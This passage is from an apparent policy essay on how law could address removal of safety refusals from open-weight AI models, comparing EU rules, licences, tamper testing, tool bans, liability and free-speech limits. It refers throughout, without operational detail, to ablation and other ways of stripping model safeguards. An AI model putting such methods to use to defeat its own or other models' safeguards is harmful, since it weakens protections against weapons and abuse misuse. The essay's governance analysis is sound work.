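The first condition resembles the engine rule on practically adjustable settings, because it makes the supplier responsible for changes that users can easily make, such as turning off an image generator's filter in a menu.

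The Omnibus doesn't define "significant", so it's unclear whether editing the weights counts. Ablation changes the part of the model that controls how it behaves, which seems significant. But it may take little time or money, and a user who downloads an edited copy modifies nothing. If courts decide that all edits to the weights are significant, developers of open models will have little reason under this law to make their safeguards tamper-resistant. If courts instead consider how much effort an edit takes, the law could become quite demanding for those developers. The EU could settle this by setting limits on time, cost and skill, as the engine rule does, with a separate test for edited copies that are already public.

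*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* set out the lawmakers' reasoning, which guides courts but doesn't bind them. They list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and refusal training, and call on providers to account for foreseeable ways around them. When someone gets around a safeguard, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. This is sensible because the developer of a downloaded model can't patch every copy. Under the recitals, testers may also use such systems to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material, where national law permits.

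The bans may also leave a gap because they apply to AI systems, and a file of weights may be only a model until someone adds the software that makes it usable. A person who uploads only the weights could argue that they haven't supplied a system.

### Users

The people who run a model are usually responsible for what they do with it. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes regardless of which model a criminal uses or whether its safety controls still work. But regulators would find individual AI users even harder to pursue than the truck owners whom the EPA mostly left to the states.

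The new EU bans also apply to anyone who uses a system to make the forbidden images, including someone who gets around its safeguards. But the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so ordinary criminal law has to cover private individuals.

Some developers, including Meta, also forbid certain uses in their models' licences. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms achieve much, and cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. Other developers use standard licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow almost any modification, including removing a model's refusals.

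A licence may also be hard to enforce. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are the output of an automated process. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract that binds the people who accept it, and someone who gets a copy from a friend may never have done so. Even with a strong licence, the developer would have to find the user, sue in the right country and decide that the case is worth the cost.

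EU rules also limit what a developer can forbid if it wants the open-source exemption. The European Commission's guidelines require the licence to let anyone change the model freely. They rule out research-only licences and those that require extra permission once a product has a certain number of users, as several of Meta's Llama licences do. Developers may include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and they may verify who is downloading the model. A clause against using the model to build weapons should therefore be acceptable, but one against removing the model's refusals restricts modification itself, so the developer could lose the exemption.

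Licence terms could still help in a few cases. A company that depends on a developer for support, or that wants to sell to cautious customers, has reasons to obey the terms. A host can also remove a copy because of a licence breach, which is much quicker than a lawsuit.

### Comparing four options

No current law clearly requires developers to test how open models behave after tampering, and people who remove a model's refusals rarely take on any legal duties by doing so. Lawmakers could address these gaps in at least four ways.

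| Option | Enforceability | Cost to research | Effect across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance at the weakest supplied setting | Good, because a regulator can download the model and test it | Low | Binds developers that want access to the market |
| Mandatory tamper testing | Good, because outsiders can repeat the tests | Low for large developers, higher for small ones | Results are useful in every country |
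| Ban on supplying removal tools | Fair against businesses, poor against anonymous volunteers | High without broad exemptions | Weak, because foreign copies stay available |
| Liability for foreseeable modification | Poor unless someone can trace the harm to a model | High for developers that can't get insurance | Weak against developers with no local assets |

**Compliance at the weakest setting** would apply the engine rule to controls that come with a model, as in the narrower range described earlier. It is easy to check and leaves people free to study and edit the weights. But it could discourage developers from supplying controls at all, since a model without them has only one setting to test. The vaccine researcher who needs fewer refusals in one subject would then lose that option. The rule could reduce this problem by setting a minimum only for the most dangerous requests and leaving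 everything else adjustable.

Current rules already allow a version of this for illegal images. The EU could extend the same reasoning to biological weapons or serious hacking without adopting the whole engine system.

**Mandatory tamper testing** would require a developer to attack its own safeguards before release and publish the results. The main objection is that nearly every model would fail, so regulators would learn nothing new. The tests should therefore also measure what the model can do once its refusals are removed. A weak model whose safeguards fail may still be safe enough to release, while a highly capable one may need filtered training data or a staged release, or may have to be withheld from the public. The regulator could then base its decision on the model's abilities and treat refusal as a small extra protection.

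The duty would need to define the attacks, budgets and judges it covers, for the reasons that TamperBench and the other experiments show. Because it would also cost money, lawmakers should probably limit it to models that approach a dangerous level of capability in preliminary tests. A limit based on training compute alone would be simpler but would miss models like DeepSeek V3. Publishing detailed attack settings could help tamperers, so developers could give the settings to the regulator and publish only the type of attack, its cost and its results.

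This option also works better across borders than the others. A British or American institute can test a Chinese model as soon as its weights are public, and other countries can use the findings. The institute can't undo the release, but it can warn software companies and hospitals about the risks to expect. If the developer cooperates, the institute can test the model before release.

**A ban on supplying removal tools** would do the most damage to research. Every test of a defence against ablation requires someone to remove refusals, and students and volunteers do this work as well as large laboratories. Lawmakers could exempt research, security testing and education, but a researcher might not know in advance whether an exemption applied. Requiring a permit would help large institutions and exclude many independent researchers, who have produced much of the evidence on tampering.

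The ban would probably stop some paid services and make tools harder for beginners to find. It would have little effect on someone who can read a published method, write their own program and share the edited model. A ban on products intended for a specific crime has a better balance of benefits and harms, because few researchers need to distribute such products.

**Liability for foreseeable modification** would let victims sue a developer that ignored an obvious risk. US judges sometimes describe negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which

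cost < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Liability could steer developers towards measures that still work after someone has published an edited copy of a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could spend $2 million to filter dangerous material out of its training data, lowering the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving is 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million, so the developer should pay for the filter. Suppose that a defence against ablation also costs $2 million but lowers the chance only from 1 to 0.9 per cent, because anyone who defeats it can publish the edited copy for everyone else. The expected saving is $1 million, less than the defence costs, so leaving it out would not be careless.

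In practice, nobody knows these probabilities well, and victims would struggle to prove their cases. They would have to identify the model, show that it gave the criminal real help and persuade a court that the criminal's own choice didn't break the causal link between the developer and the harm. Persuading the court is easier when the modification was predictable, but identifying the model may be impossible if the criminal ran it privately.

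The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes a related approach. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Liability depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an edited model should therefore be exempt, while a company that sells access to one may not be. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services.

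The best starting point seems to be mandatory testing for the most capable models and a minimum standard for the controls that developers supply. Liability could support both if developers that did the required tests and acted on the results had a defence in court. Otherwise, developers might avoid looking for weaknesses that a victim's lawyer could later use against them.

### Free speech and the right to modify

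Any US law in this area could face a First Amendment challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court treated the source code of an encryption program as protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

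These cases suggest that legal protection depends partly on the form of a publication. A paper that explains how refusal works has strong protection, and a law against publishing one would probably fail. A ready-to-use tool is closer to the DVD program. Weights may have the weakest claim to protection, because people can't read ideas from billions of numbers, but courts haven't decided this.

A deeper problem with a general ban on removing refusals is that it would give a company's content policy the force of law. Emission controls exist to meet limits that the government sets, whereas a model's refusals reflect what its developer chose to forbid. That may include explosives, but also sexual fiction, political topics or insults. The ban would therefore stop adults from producing legal material, which would be hard to defend in court or on principle. A law that protected only refusals to help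 with mass-casualty weapons or child abuse would avoid most of this difficulty.

The EU's reasoning for its new bans follows this narrower approach. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* accept that the bans interfere with free expression and the freedom to run a business. They justify this partly on the grounds that the bans allow consensual images and require only reasonable safeguards in systems that aren't meant for abuse.

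The right to modify a model matters for more than free speech. A hospital may need to adapt one to its records, and a speaker of a small language may be the only person willing to make it work in that language. Either might unintentionally weaken its refusals. US repair rules let vehicle owners temporarily disable an emission control because they have to restore it before driving again. Model modification has no equivalent point when the work is finished and someone can check it, so a law that allowed only temporary changes would make little sense. A more practical law would leave private modification unregulated and instead regulate the release of highly capable models, the sale of services that run copies without safety controls, and the harm that people do with them.
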